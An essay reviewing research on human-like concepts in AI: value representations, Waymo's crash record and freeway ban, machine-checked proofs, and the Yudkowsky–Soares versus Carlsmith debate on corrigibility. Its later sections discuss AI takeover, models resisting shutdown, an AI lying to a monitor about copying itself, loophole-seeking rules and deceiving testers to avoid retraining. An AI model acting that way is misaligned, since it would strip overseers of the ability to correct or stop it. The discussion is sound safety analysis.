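The adversarial tests used harmful requests in unfamiliar forms that a person would still easily recognize as harmful. The improvement held across models of different sizes and several kinds of attack. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on answers learns how to respond to familiar wordings, while a model with better-organized categories represents a disguised request as similar to the harmful ones it has already learned.

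This is stronger evidence than most for a link between human-like concepts and safety, because both methods used the same human data. But the methods also trained different parts of the model, so the human structure may not have caused the improvement. *AligNet* raised the same problem for image models, because much of the gain remained without the human judgements. For language models, *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* describes a method that disrupts the representations behind harmful behaviour and cuts the success of attacks by up to 95%, without trying to reproduce human categories. A useful control would apply representational similarity optimization to well-organized categories that don't match human ones.

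By contrast, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' internal activity separates moral concepts much as human judgements do, and that this separation emerges during pretraining. The two findings may be compatible, because that study measured activity along axes chosen to capture moral differences. A model can separate moral concepts along one axis even if other differences, such as topic or style, largely determine which sentences lie close together.

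### Teaching one value changes others

How a model represents values also affects what else it learns when developers teach it one of them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and tested each copy on scenarios in which two values conflict.

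The score is the share of the possible change that occurred. Suppose a model chose honesty in 60% of conflicts before it was trained on kindness. If that rose to 70% afterwards, the increase was 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, for a score of 0.25. If it fell to 45%, the decrease was 15 of a possible 60 points, for a score of −0.25.

To predict these side effects, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity for responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it. They used the difference as the model's representation of that value. Similarity between two such representations correlated at 0.45 with how much training on one value affected the other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values correlated at only 0.05, so two values can sound alike and still have little effect on each other in training.

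Liu and colleagues then trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values. When the values in a set had more similar internal representations, the trained model tended to keep to them more reliably after the researchers inserted a contrary reply into the conversation (a correlation of 0.43).

These results support the idea that a learner generalizes values according to its own similarity space. They also weaken the case for making that space human-like, because developers can measure it as it is and use it to anticipate side effects. The predictions are still rough. The best any measure of this kind could have achieved was about 0.89. The study also used computer comparisons of written descriptions instead of people's judgments of which values are similar, so it can't show whether a more human-like space would produce fewer surprises.

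### Whose judgements count as human

All these methods need human judgments as a standard, so the choice of people affects what the machine learns. Wynn and colleagues used ratings from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the program learned the average of 20 people's answers. A program that learns this average perfectly could still misjudge what a particular user would find disloyal or unfair.

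In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese language models and 47 people in the United States everyday dilemmas from Reddit, each with four possible actions expressing different values. The average person's priorities correlated at 0.99 with the average model's, but individual people differed from one another much more than the models did. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more.

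*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 25 normatively sensitive concepts. The language model in the study was typically closer to an individual person than people were to one another, but on every concept its answers varied less than people's. A model near the middle of a diverse group will score well on most tests of agreement, even if it leaves out the views of people far from the middle. Wynn and colleagues suggest studying whether aligning a machine's representations with a particular person's would help it learn that person's values.

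### From representing a value to acting on it

A model can also represent a moral distinction without using it. Language models sometimes change their moral verdict when someone describes the same event differently. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a pretrained model's internal activity already contained information about how a description framed an event, but that this information affected its judgement only after instruction tuning. The tuning changed how the model used the representation, which may also be how training on answers can teach moral judgements while leaving the underlying categories largely unchanged. In this case, using the representation didn't improve the model's verdicts, because it made them depend on wording.

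The values a model endorses only weakly predict the actions it chooses. In the study by Huang and colleagues, models' answers to a standard values questionnaire correlated at 0.32 with their choices in the dilemmas. The correlation for people was not much higher, at 0.41. Choosing from a list is also very different from acting, because the choice affects no one.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested written advice instead. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, GPT-4o first stated which of ten values the advice should encourage or discourage, and then wrote the advice. The match between its advice and its stated values scored 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would score about 0.30. The score fell to 0.42 when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering. Two of the three other models tested also did worse with reasoning, while Gemini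 3 Flash did slightly better.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which treats advice that never mentions a value as neutral towards it, so a model loses points if it endorses security and then gives sensible advice on another part of the problem. Rakshit and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a system that checks for missing or conflicting values. Rewriting the finished advice helped more than correcting the reasoning behind it, though the system used the same kind of automated judge to find conflicts as was used to score the results.

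## Safety shown by track record or proof instead of human-like concepts

A model can represent a value without acting on it, so it may be better to check its actions directly. People can look at a system's record, such as crash figures for driverless cars, or sometimes prove mathematically that it will never do a certain thing, as with software. Neither crash figures nor software proofs describe how an AI system represents anything, so what they imply about concepts has to be inferred.

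### Waymo's safety record

Waymo provides more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week in US cities. By June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver. In the company's own comparison with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

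Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco.

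A passenger can use these figures without knowing how the car tells a cyclist from a lamp post. The figures show that people can measure a system's safety without first working out what its concepts are. But they leave open whether a car with non-human concepts would be safe, because Waymo's cars may well use many of the same categories as people.

### Why California took the cars off the freeway

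On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of freeway south of San Francisco that was closed for construction. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. Waymo told Sataua that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

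Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and it brought them back gradually from late July. In between, it recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The DMV acted in November because of "recurring incursions" despite these corrections, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice more, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

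A fleet can have a low crash rate despite failures like these because the rate averages over every mile, and cars seldom meet a closure. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, comes to 100 closures, enters ten of them and crashes once as a result. Most people would be alarmed that the cars entered one closure in ten, but the crash adds only 0.1 crashes per million miles to the fleet's rate. If the cars enter all ten without hitting anything, the crash rate doesn't rise.

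A regulator has good reasons to care about such failures even when the average safety record is excellent. Road workers stand behind cones because they expect drivers to understand what cones mean, and patrol officers slowing traffic expect drivers not to go around them. Because Waymo's cars share software, one fault can send several of them into the same closure, whereas a person who misreads a closure sign is only one driver. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, so a fair comparison would count how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each do so per closure they meet.

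California officials identified the conditions in which Waymo's cars failed and banned them from freeways until the company can show that they handle closures and emergency vehicles safely. Officials didn't need to know the cars' concepts to do this. But the corrections after the May incidents did not last. If engineers don't know what a car responds to when it enters a closure, they will struggle to tell whether a fix that works at one site will work at the next. Knowing what the car represents might help them tell, even if safety doesn't strictly require it.

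### How much a record can prove

A track record also needs to be very long to rule out rare failures. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a car that has driven a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. That "probably" is fairly weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance (*e*⁻¹) of driving a million miles without one.

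If a kind of accident hasn't happened in *n* miles, one can be 95% confident that it happens less than about 3/*n* times per mile. So a kind of accident that hasn't happened in 270 million miles could still happen about once every 90 million miles.

Even that conclusion assumes that the future will be like the past. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps updating its software, so many of the recorded miles were driven on earlier versions. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so its overall record is probably better evidence of safety on city streets than on freeways.

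Relying on a track record works least well for disasters that must not happen even once, because nobody can collect a useful accident rate for them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testing also can't easily rule out an AI that recognizes tests and behaves well only during them.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. In formal verification, someone states a property that a program should have and then proves that the program has it. This used to take years of expert work, so few projects attempted it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out formal verification on 123 open-source software libraries.

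The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. The project turned these tests into proofs:

1. Anthropic restated each test as a claim about every possible input under 64 megabytes. The claim was that the program would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
2. Claude wrote a proof of the claim in Rocq, a language for formal proofs.
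3. Rocq's kernel, the part of the system that checks proofs, tested the result against the claim.

There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs of that size, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

People can rely on a machine-checked proof from Claude without trusting Claude or understanding how it found the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine once and then reuse. Claude's proofs are no less valid if it thinks about memory errors in terms that no programmer would recognize. This is probably the clearest case in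 which an AI's concepts make no difference to whether people can safely use its work.

The proof covers only the claimed property, though. For example, a sorting program that always returned an empty list could still be proved to always return a list in the right order. Claude's proofs don't show that the libraries do what their users want or that the libraries have no other bugs. The proofs also rely on a simplified description of the processor and operating system.

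People therefore still have to read and trust the statements that a proof starts from. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. One was forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read their earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a machine checks, but the proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which is still a lot to get right. Those lines define the security properties and describe how the processor behaves, and a person guided the agent that wrote the definitions.

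Errors can also lie outside what the proof covers. The blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression program zlib and found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) suggests naming the proved properties instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles also thinks that correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users, just as an engineer can state precisely what a car's engine should do but has no formula for a good seat.

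### Extending proof to AI systems

Claude's proofs are about the libraries, not about Claude. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for the behaviour of AI systems themselves, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions could affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
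- A verifier proves that the AI will stay within the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

For a driverless car, the world model would include other vehicles, pedestrians and the weather. The specification would be a ranked list of rules, so that avoiding a pedestrian could take priority over staying in lane. Monitors in the car would check whether the road still matched the world model, and hand over to a simpler backup system if it didn't. If engineers left construction closures out of the model, a proof would not cover what the car does at one, and they would have to rely on the monitors to detect the mismatch.

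The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most *ε*. Dalrymple and colleagues put the chance that the AI actually stays within the specification at no less than (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if the chance of error per step is 1 in 10,000, and about 37% if it is 1 in 1,000.

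Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI, provided that the verifier and the world model establish it. They also point out that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole car even when they can't define what it means for its vision system to classify objects correctly. A rule such as "never touch a solid object" applies whether the car classifies the object as a pedestrian, a post or something that no human language has a word for.

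### The concept of harm

Many safety rules depend on human concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful. That would avoid some of these problems, but someone would then have to find out what the chatbot believes, which is difficult if it is a black box.

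Instead of harm itself, engineers could measure something easier, such as injuries or complaints. These usually rise and fall with harm, but that can change when an AI tries hard to reduce them. For example, a chatbot could cut complaints by persuading people not to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

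Another option is to write the specification in formal logic but use a neural network to classify what counts as harm. The network's concept of harm would then need to match the human one very closely, even in unusual cases. An AI searching for plans that the specification allows may find the cases where the network is wrong, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples.

The objection that proof only moves the concept problem into the specification therefore seems right for rules like this. Some of the problem also moves into the world model, since Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to understand and check it. Moving the problem still helps, because people can examine and correct a specification separately from the AI, and several AI systems with very different concepts can use the same specification.

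Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety require people to specify what they want in some form, and that AI could help them do it, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. They also list useful guarantees that don't rely on the concept of harm, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. People still have to decide which pathogens to prohibit, but the machine needs only a precise description of them.

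### Narrow and open-ended tasks

Some AI safety researchers think an AI doesn't need to generalize as people do to be safe at narrow tasks, such as playing Go, proving theorems and probably a good deal of engineering. AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts, for example, can't hurt anyone while it is only choosing chess moves. For sufficiently general and open-ended tasks, these researchers think that human-like generalization is necessary and that this requires human-like representations. Otherwise, even an AI with good goals could make a catastrophic mistake because it didn't recognize what people would regard as a catastrophe.

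Others accept that AI systems will probably generalize differently from people, but think the resulting well-meant mistakes will be rare. They would also rather have an AI that reliably avoids drastic actions in unfamiliar situations than one whose safety depends on a detailed theory of how it will generalize. Human-like generalization would not prevent every disaster either, since a person, like an AI, might start a nuclear war by accident.

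Driving falls somewhere between the two kinds of task. Most of it is repetitive enough for a long track record to be informative, but it occasionally requires working out what a person wants, such as when an officer waves a car to a stop.

Both sides agree that if people can break an open-ended task into narrow ones, the narrow tasks don't require human-like generalization. Claude's verification project was enormous but consisted of 239 separate claims, each of which a program could check. A task such as advising a government during a crisis seems much harder to divide up, because deciding what counts as a good outcome is part of the work.

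## The argument over AI motives built from non-human concepts

When people give an AI a task too open-ended for them to divide up and check, the outcome depends partly on what the AI is trying to do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that current methods will give AI systems motives very unlike ours. They expect this to cause human extinction once someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

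The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), an essay he wrote shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. By "human-like" motives he means motives structured by human concepts, whether or not any person has those motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have human-like motives in this sense, provided it understood "paperclip" as people do.

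### From strange drives to a worthless future

Carlsmith summarizes the book's central argument in four steps:

1. AI systems built with anything like current techniques will acquire a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such a system most wants will be basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligence with such drives will be able to take over the world and reshape it to get what it most wants.
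4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with these techniques, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to people.

The book argues for the first three steps in the chapters "You Don't Get What You Train For", "Its Favorite Things" and "We'd Lose". Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want sex and rich food instead. Satisfying those wants led to surviving children until people invented condoms and ice cream. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described very smart systems rearranging the world for their own strange purposes, so that "we die as a side effect".

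Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that an AI with some human-like drives would create a partly good future in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement. They imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could get that close could probably add the missing value too, but they use the example to show that one missing value can spoil the result.

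They also argue that caring about people in a slightly wrong way is different from caring about them in the right way but only a little. An AI might want to preserve humanity but edit people to suit its tastes, much as some conservationists would rid nature of parasites that cause agony. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, including somebody's wish for humanity to be destroyed.

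The fragility of value is the idea that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless world. Whether they do depends on how hard a system pursues its goal. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that an optimizer will often give extreme values to anything its goal omits. Suppose an AI divides a budget between factory output, which counts towards its goal, and clean air, which doesn't. Moving money from clean air to output always improves its score, so the highest-scoring plan spends nothing on clean air.

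Yudkowsky and Soares write that someone could, in theory, build an AI that wants to do what people mean, without listing every human preference, but they think today's methods are far too crude for this. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky also says he expects an AI's values to be roughly right in training but very different outside training from what its developers hoped for. He doesn't expect a near miss, such as an AI that shares every human value except novelty.

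Lawfare's review judged the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Carlsmith's reply mostly concerns the first question.

### Which systems need exactly the right values

Carlsmith is not sure that AI motives will be strange. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty before developers start to shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith thinks an AI's early understanding of human concepts makes them more likely to structure its motives, although an AI can understand honesty without caring about it.

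He nevertheless finds strange motives plausible. He cites reasoning that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research recorded, in which a model used phrases such as "disclaim marinade" while considering how to answer. He therefore asks what would follow if AIs had such motives.

He accepts that a slightly wrong set of values would be disastrous in what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people leave to optimize the future and cannot correct. But he thinks developers should aim for a corrigible AI, which follows instructions, lets people retrain it or shut it down, and refuses to seize power, even if its values are imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is a better aim for now, but expect it to fail too.

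The difference lies partly in whether a motive applies to outcomes or to actions. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible in the world would tell one lie to prevent five, while an AI that refuses to lie would not, even if refusing led it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants an AI's motive to follow instructions to apply to its actions. Such an AI would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then follow no further instructions, whereas an AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible would have a reason to resist.

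People will still want AI to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith's ideal system would do so only because it was instructed to, and the same instructions could forbid breaking the law or resisting shutdown. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it wanted to obey. This is less of a problem for Carlsmith's immediate proposal to use moderately capable systems to help make later ones safe.

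A reader of the essay also noted that the book's warning covers *anyone* building a superintelligence, and that one developer's success with a corrigible system would not stop another from building a dangerous one.

### Honesty and "schmonesty"

To show how a non-human concept could still be safe, Carlsmith imagines two AI systems that differ in one respect. The first has a commitment to honesty that keeps it from seizing power, even when lying would help it do so. He stipulates that this commitment works, so the AI doesn't look for loopholes or build another AI to lie for it. The second has a commitment to "schmonesty", a concept that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from honesty in some other cases.

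The second AI is not necessarily dangerous. Schmonesty matched honesty throughout training, and the two may also match in the new cases that matter. Carlsmith compares this with two honest people, Bob and Sally, who agree about everyday cases but would disagree about some bizarre ones. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, the slight difference in Bob's concept is no reason to expect him to lie.

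Whether schmonesty is safe depends on how it differs from honesty. Suppose it permits false statements to other machines, and the AI talked only to people in training. If an automated monitor later asks whether the AI has copied itself to another computer, schmonesty allows it to lie. If schmonesty instead forbids writing fiction, the AI will be less useful to novelists, but people won't lose control of it. The two versions could be equally far from human honesty by some overall measure of similarity.

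Carlsmith concedes that non-human concepts make generalization harder to predict, since developers can't use their own sense of honesty to guess how an AI will apply schmonesty. But he points out that similarity to humans is only one possible reason to be confident about how an AI will behave.

### Recognizing a cat and making the most cat-like image

Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with pictures. An image classifier may recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs even though adversarial examples can fool it. It only needs to classify enough of the pictures it is actually given correctly. Producing the most cat-like image possible is a harder test. The system searches for whatever scores highest on its concept of a cat, so small errors in that concept can dominate the result.

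He thinks a sovereign AI would be like the system that searches for the most cat-like image, because it would look for the world that best fits its values. A corrigible AI would be more like the classifier, because it would sort possible actions into acceptable and unacceptable, then choose among the acceptable ones for other reasons. An honest person likewise rules out lies and then decides what to say, rather than looking for the most honest possible statement.

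Even an AI that looked for the most schmonest action might be odd without being dangerous. An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to seek power, because power would help it achieve that goal. Carlsmith sees no comparable reason why the most schmonest action would involve taking over the world.

There is no obvious way to find an AI's most cat-like image. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith noted that ChatGPT produces an ordinary cat when asked for one. A mathematical search for the image that a network scores most highly as a cat might produce something much stranger. Asking an AI about its concept may therefore not reveal what optimizing for that concept would produce.

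### Whether corrigibility is fragile

Carlsmith thinks the book never makes the argument it needs. The fragility of value is a claim about outcomes, that the best world according to slightly wrong values is probably worthless according to the right ones. He asks for an equivalent argument about corrigibility. It would have to show that if one set of decision rules keeps an AI correctable in new situations, a slightly different set that produced identical behaviour in every test would probably lead it to seize power. It would also have to explain why AI systems have generalized as well as they have.

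The book's supplement comes closest to this in *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for corrigibility will probably produce a brittle substitute that looks right in tests but goes wrong as the system becomes more capable. They also think corrigibility conflicts with intelligence itself, because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, including any developer safeguards that get in the way of a goal.

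*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* supports this argument with a simple model of a shutdown button. An AI that pursues a goal will try to stop people from pressing the button, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Suppose its designers instead score it on the goal while the button is unpressed, and on shutting down cleanly once someone presses it. If the AI expects 10 points from carrying on and 6 from shutting down, it will still protect the button. If a setback reduces the 10 to 4, it will expect a higher score from shutting down, and may frighten the user into pressing the button. Making the two scores equal works only until the AI's expectations change again.

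MIRI held workshops on the problem, but the mathematicians who attended found no good solution. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a commentary on the supplement, reports that an earlier draft said the intuitions from this research were the real reason the authors were so confident that alignment is hard.

Carlsmith objects that this work concentrates on agents that rank whole futures and always pursue the best one by a fixed standard. He expects corrigibility to come from rules about actions, and an agent that follows such rules doesn't fit that description. Yudkowsky has argued that capable agents will avoid such rules because inconsistent choices leave them worse off. Carlsmith replies that an agent that refuses to lie at a given time can still choose consistently at that time, and that it may lose little by refusing.

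The off-switch model shows that several simple designs fail. It doesn't show how much a trained system's concept of obedience can vary before the system becomes dangerous, so Carlsmith's request is still unmet. But the supplement's point about obstacles doesn't depend on the model and applies to any AI that works hard towards a goal under rules that make the goal harder to reach.

One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cited an experiment as evidence against a general drive to resist shutdown. Models in the experiment had resisted shutdown while working on a task, but resistance fell to zero when the researchers told them that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing, or that another model would take over. This suggests that the models were giving the task too much weight and that clear instructions could correct this. The result is weaker evidence about systems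 whose own goals conflict with their instructions.

### Obeying a rule only to the letter

An AI with a firm rule against lying could still look for a way to take power without telling a lie. When a rule blocks one plan, the system may move to the most similar plan that the rule allows, which AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. Carlsmith regards this as a serious problem and adds that it also applies to an AI with perfectly human concepts, because a plan can satisfy a human rule and still be terrible.

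Giving a rule more weight isn't a complete solution. If the weight is too low, the AI will break the rule when enough is at stake. If a rule against lying has unlimited weight, the AI may become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says could count as a lie, and be of little use. Carlsmith therefore favours strong but finite weights, which developers would have to get roughly right.

A questioner at his talk argued that image classifiers make AI look safer than it is, because classifiers don't search for plans. If one in every 1,000 plans an AI might consider is dishonest but allowed by schmonesty, an AI that takes the first plan it generates has a 0.1% chance of choosing a dishonest one. If it considers 1,000 separate plans and the dishonest ones make the most money, that chance rises to 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. A small error in classifying ordinary plans can therefore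 become a large one when the system selects the plans that score best.

Carlsmith agrees that search is a good reason to worry about generalization. But he still thinks rules that reject actions are less exposed to this problem than a goal the AI tries to maximize, and that developers may be able to block enough of the dangerous plans. His case is stronger when the AI pursues a goal only because it was instructed to. If its concept of following instructions breaks down, its pursuit of the goal may break down too, which would make the AI useless but not dangerous.

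One commenter on the essay questioned whether training would produce deep commitments to rules. The commenter thinks people keep to norms largely because they find it rewarding to see themselves as good. AI training mostly rewards results, so an AI may follow a rule only superficially while pursuing some other goal. The commenter would prefer to give the AI a single goal of keeping its human overseers in control, so that it uses its planning ability to help them correct it. That removes some of the conflict between rules and goals, but the approach depends heavily on the AI's concept of being in control.

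### Situations far from training

Today's AI systems may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike those in their training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to meet them constantly, because its intelligence will give it options that no person or AI has had before. Similarly, almost everything in a modern supermarket would have been extraordinary to our distant ancestors.

Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could hold an AI's abilities fixed while they test it, and give it more responsibility only afterward. He compares this to getting to know a person well before giving them an important job, which is much less risky than giving them the job along with a drug that raises their intelligence and alters their mind. Developers might also keep training the AI on the work it does, so that it has less need to generalize.

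Another questioner at the talk described a less orderly future, in which an AI that does most of a company's research invents a new kind of AI that works quite differently. A rival country has stolen the current system, so the company has two months to put a million copies of the new one in charge. Carlsmith accepted that safety methods might not carry over to a new type of system, and that a sudden rise in ability could coincide with the start of deliberate deception. His argument is therefore most convincing if AI develops in small steps and developers have time to test each one.

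### When the AI's picture of the world changes

A concept can also fail when the AI's understanding of the world changes. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose concept of lying depends on something like Newtonian physics. If the AI starts to think in terms of something like quantum mechanics, the old concept may no longer apply to anything in the world as the AI now understands it.

In 2015, Kaj Sotala, a researcher associated with MIRI, asked what happens to a value when its owner discovers a dimension that the value doesn't cover. For example, people didn't have to decide how far up land ownership went until they could fly. Sotala suggests that they then extended the concept of ownership in the way that best served their other values. Flying high over a farm does the farmer no harm, and asking every landowner for permission would make air travel nearly impossible.

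He applied the same idea to an AI with orders to stay in a box. Suppose it learns that location is not a fundamental property in quantum physics. It might conclude that "in the box" no longer means anything and that it is free to leave. But a physicist who learns the same theory doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because they still want to be healthy and see friends, and the everyday picture of the world remains the best guide to both.

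Sotala argues that people and other learners form concepts partly to obtain rewards. He gives the example of an AI that learned to play the video game *Space Invaders* and represented game positions as similar when it expected similar future scores from them, even if they looked different on the screen. He proposes that an AI should define its rewards in terms of its old picture of the world, and extend its concepts in whichever way earns the most reward by that standard. Redefining "location" would then earn the AI no extra reward, because it would still be outside the box in the old sense.

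Sotala admits that he had no rigorous version of this. A reader pointed out that developers would have to write the AI's first goals in terms of a crude picture of the world, and that those goals would then have to develop into the right ones for a superintelligence. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem. The aeroplane example shows why it is hard, since landowners who valued complete control would have extended the concept of ownership differently from people who wanted to fly. Similarly, an AI could extend a human concept in a way that is sensible by its own values but that people would reject.

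Sotala had also proposed a way to reduce the problem from the start. His 2015 paper *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* reviews evidence that the brain forms concepts with a fairly small set of rules, which an AI might be able to use too. More recently, Stuart Armstrong has studied how to extend a concept to new situations, which he calls "concept extrapolation". In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Filan and Armstrong discuss whether this is possible and whether a concept has only one correct extension.

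Some concepts are probably more stable than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that concepts of everyday objects, such as dogs and tables, are unlikely to become less human-like as an AI improves, because there may be no better way to pick those objects out. It predicts new concepts in physics, mathematics and specialized work, where people keep replacing their own. If so, a rule against disabling a particular switch may survive changes in how the AI understands the world better than a rule against manipulating people would. The natural abstraction hypothesis would also support optimism about concepts of ordinary objects. The essay also describes a much worse case, in which a correctable AI stops believing that human beings exist and so no longer has anyone to accept correction from.

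### Human-like motives can be dangerous too

An AI can share human concepts without sharing human values, as the paperclip-maker example shows. A fraudster understands honesty well enough to know which lies people will believe, and a dictator may understand freedom as well as anyone.

Copying human motives would not be enough either. People deceive one another and seek power, and they usually resist being killed or brainwashed, the closest human equivalents of shutdown and retraining. Carlsmith notes that giving a person unlimited power would also be a dangerous gamble. The usual argument that value is fragile seems to apply to people too, since two people with slightly different values might want very different worlds if each could optimize the future without limit.

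Even perfect human values would not make an AI correctable. If such an AI were certain that it could create the best possible future, it would have a reason to take control from people who might make mistakes. People would then no longer be in charge of the future, though it might be a good one.

Human-like motives could also create problems that a less human-like system would not have. Carlsmith suggests that language models may learn to play human-like characters from their training text. Researchers have found that training a model on bad code can make it behave badly in general, as if it had inferred what kind of person would write such code. A human-like character might react as a person would to constant monitoring and the prospect of deletion. For some safety purposes, an AI that didn't mind being switched off would be better than a human-like one.

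### Whether tests can find the dangerous differences

Both sides can accept that an AI's concepts will sometimes differ from ours. They disagree about how much the concepts will differ in the dangerous cases that actually arise, and about whether developers can find out beforehand. A dangerous case is one where the AI has a real opportunity to escape human control. Carlsmith's position requires that in those cases the AI either follows its instructions or fails without causing a catastrophe.

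An overall score for how closely the AI's concepts match ours can't settle this, because it averages over many ordinary cases. Random testing may also miss the difference, since the cases that reveal it may be rare. Developers would have to search deliberately for cases where honesty and schmonesty lead to different behavior.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such a search, as long as the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can train a system on one set of situations, test it on a very different set and learn which kinds of training generalize well. He points out that human evolution involved no such tests. Someone who offered contraceptives to our ancestors would soon have learned that they didn't want descendants above all else.

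He acknowledges that his reply does not address deliberate deception. If an AI's strange drives include a long-term goal, it may behave well in tests so that developers don't change it. Carlsmith wrote in late 2025 that nobody had yet seen an AI deceive people because it had reasoned that its ideal world would be worthless to them. Models had deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for understandable purposes such as finishing a task.

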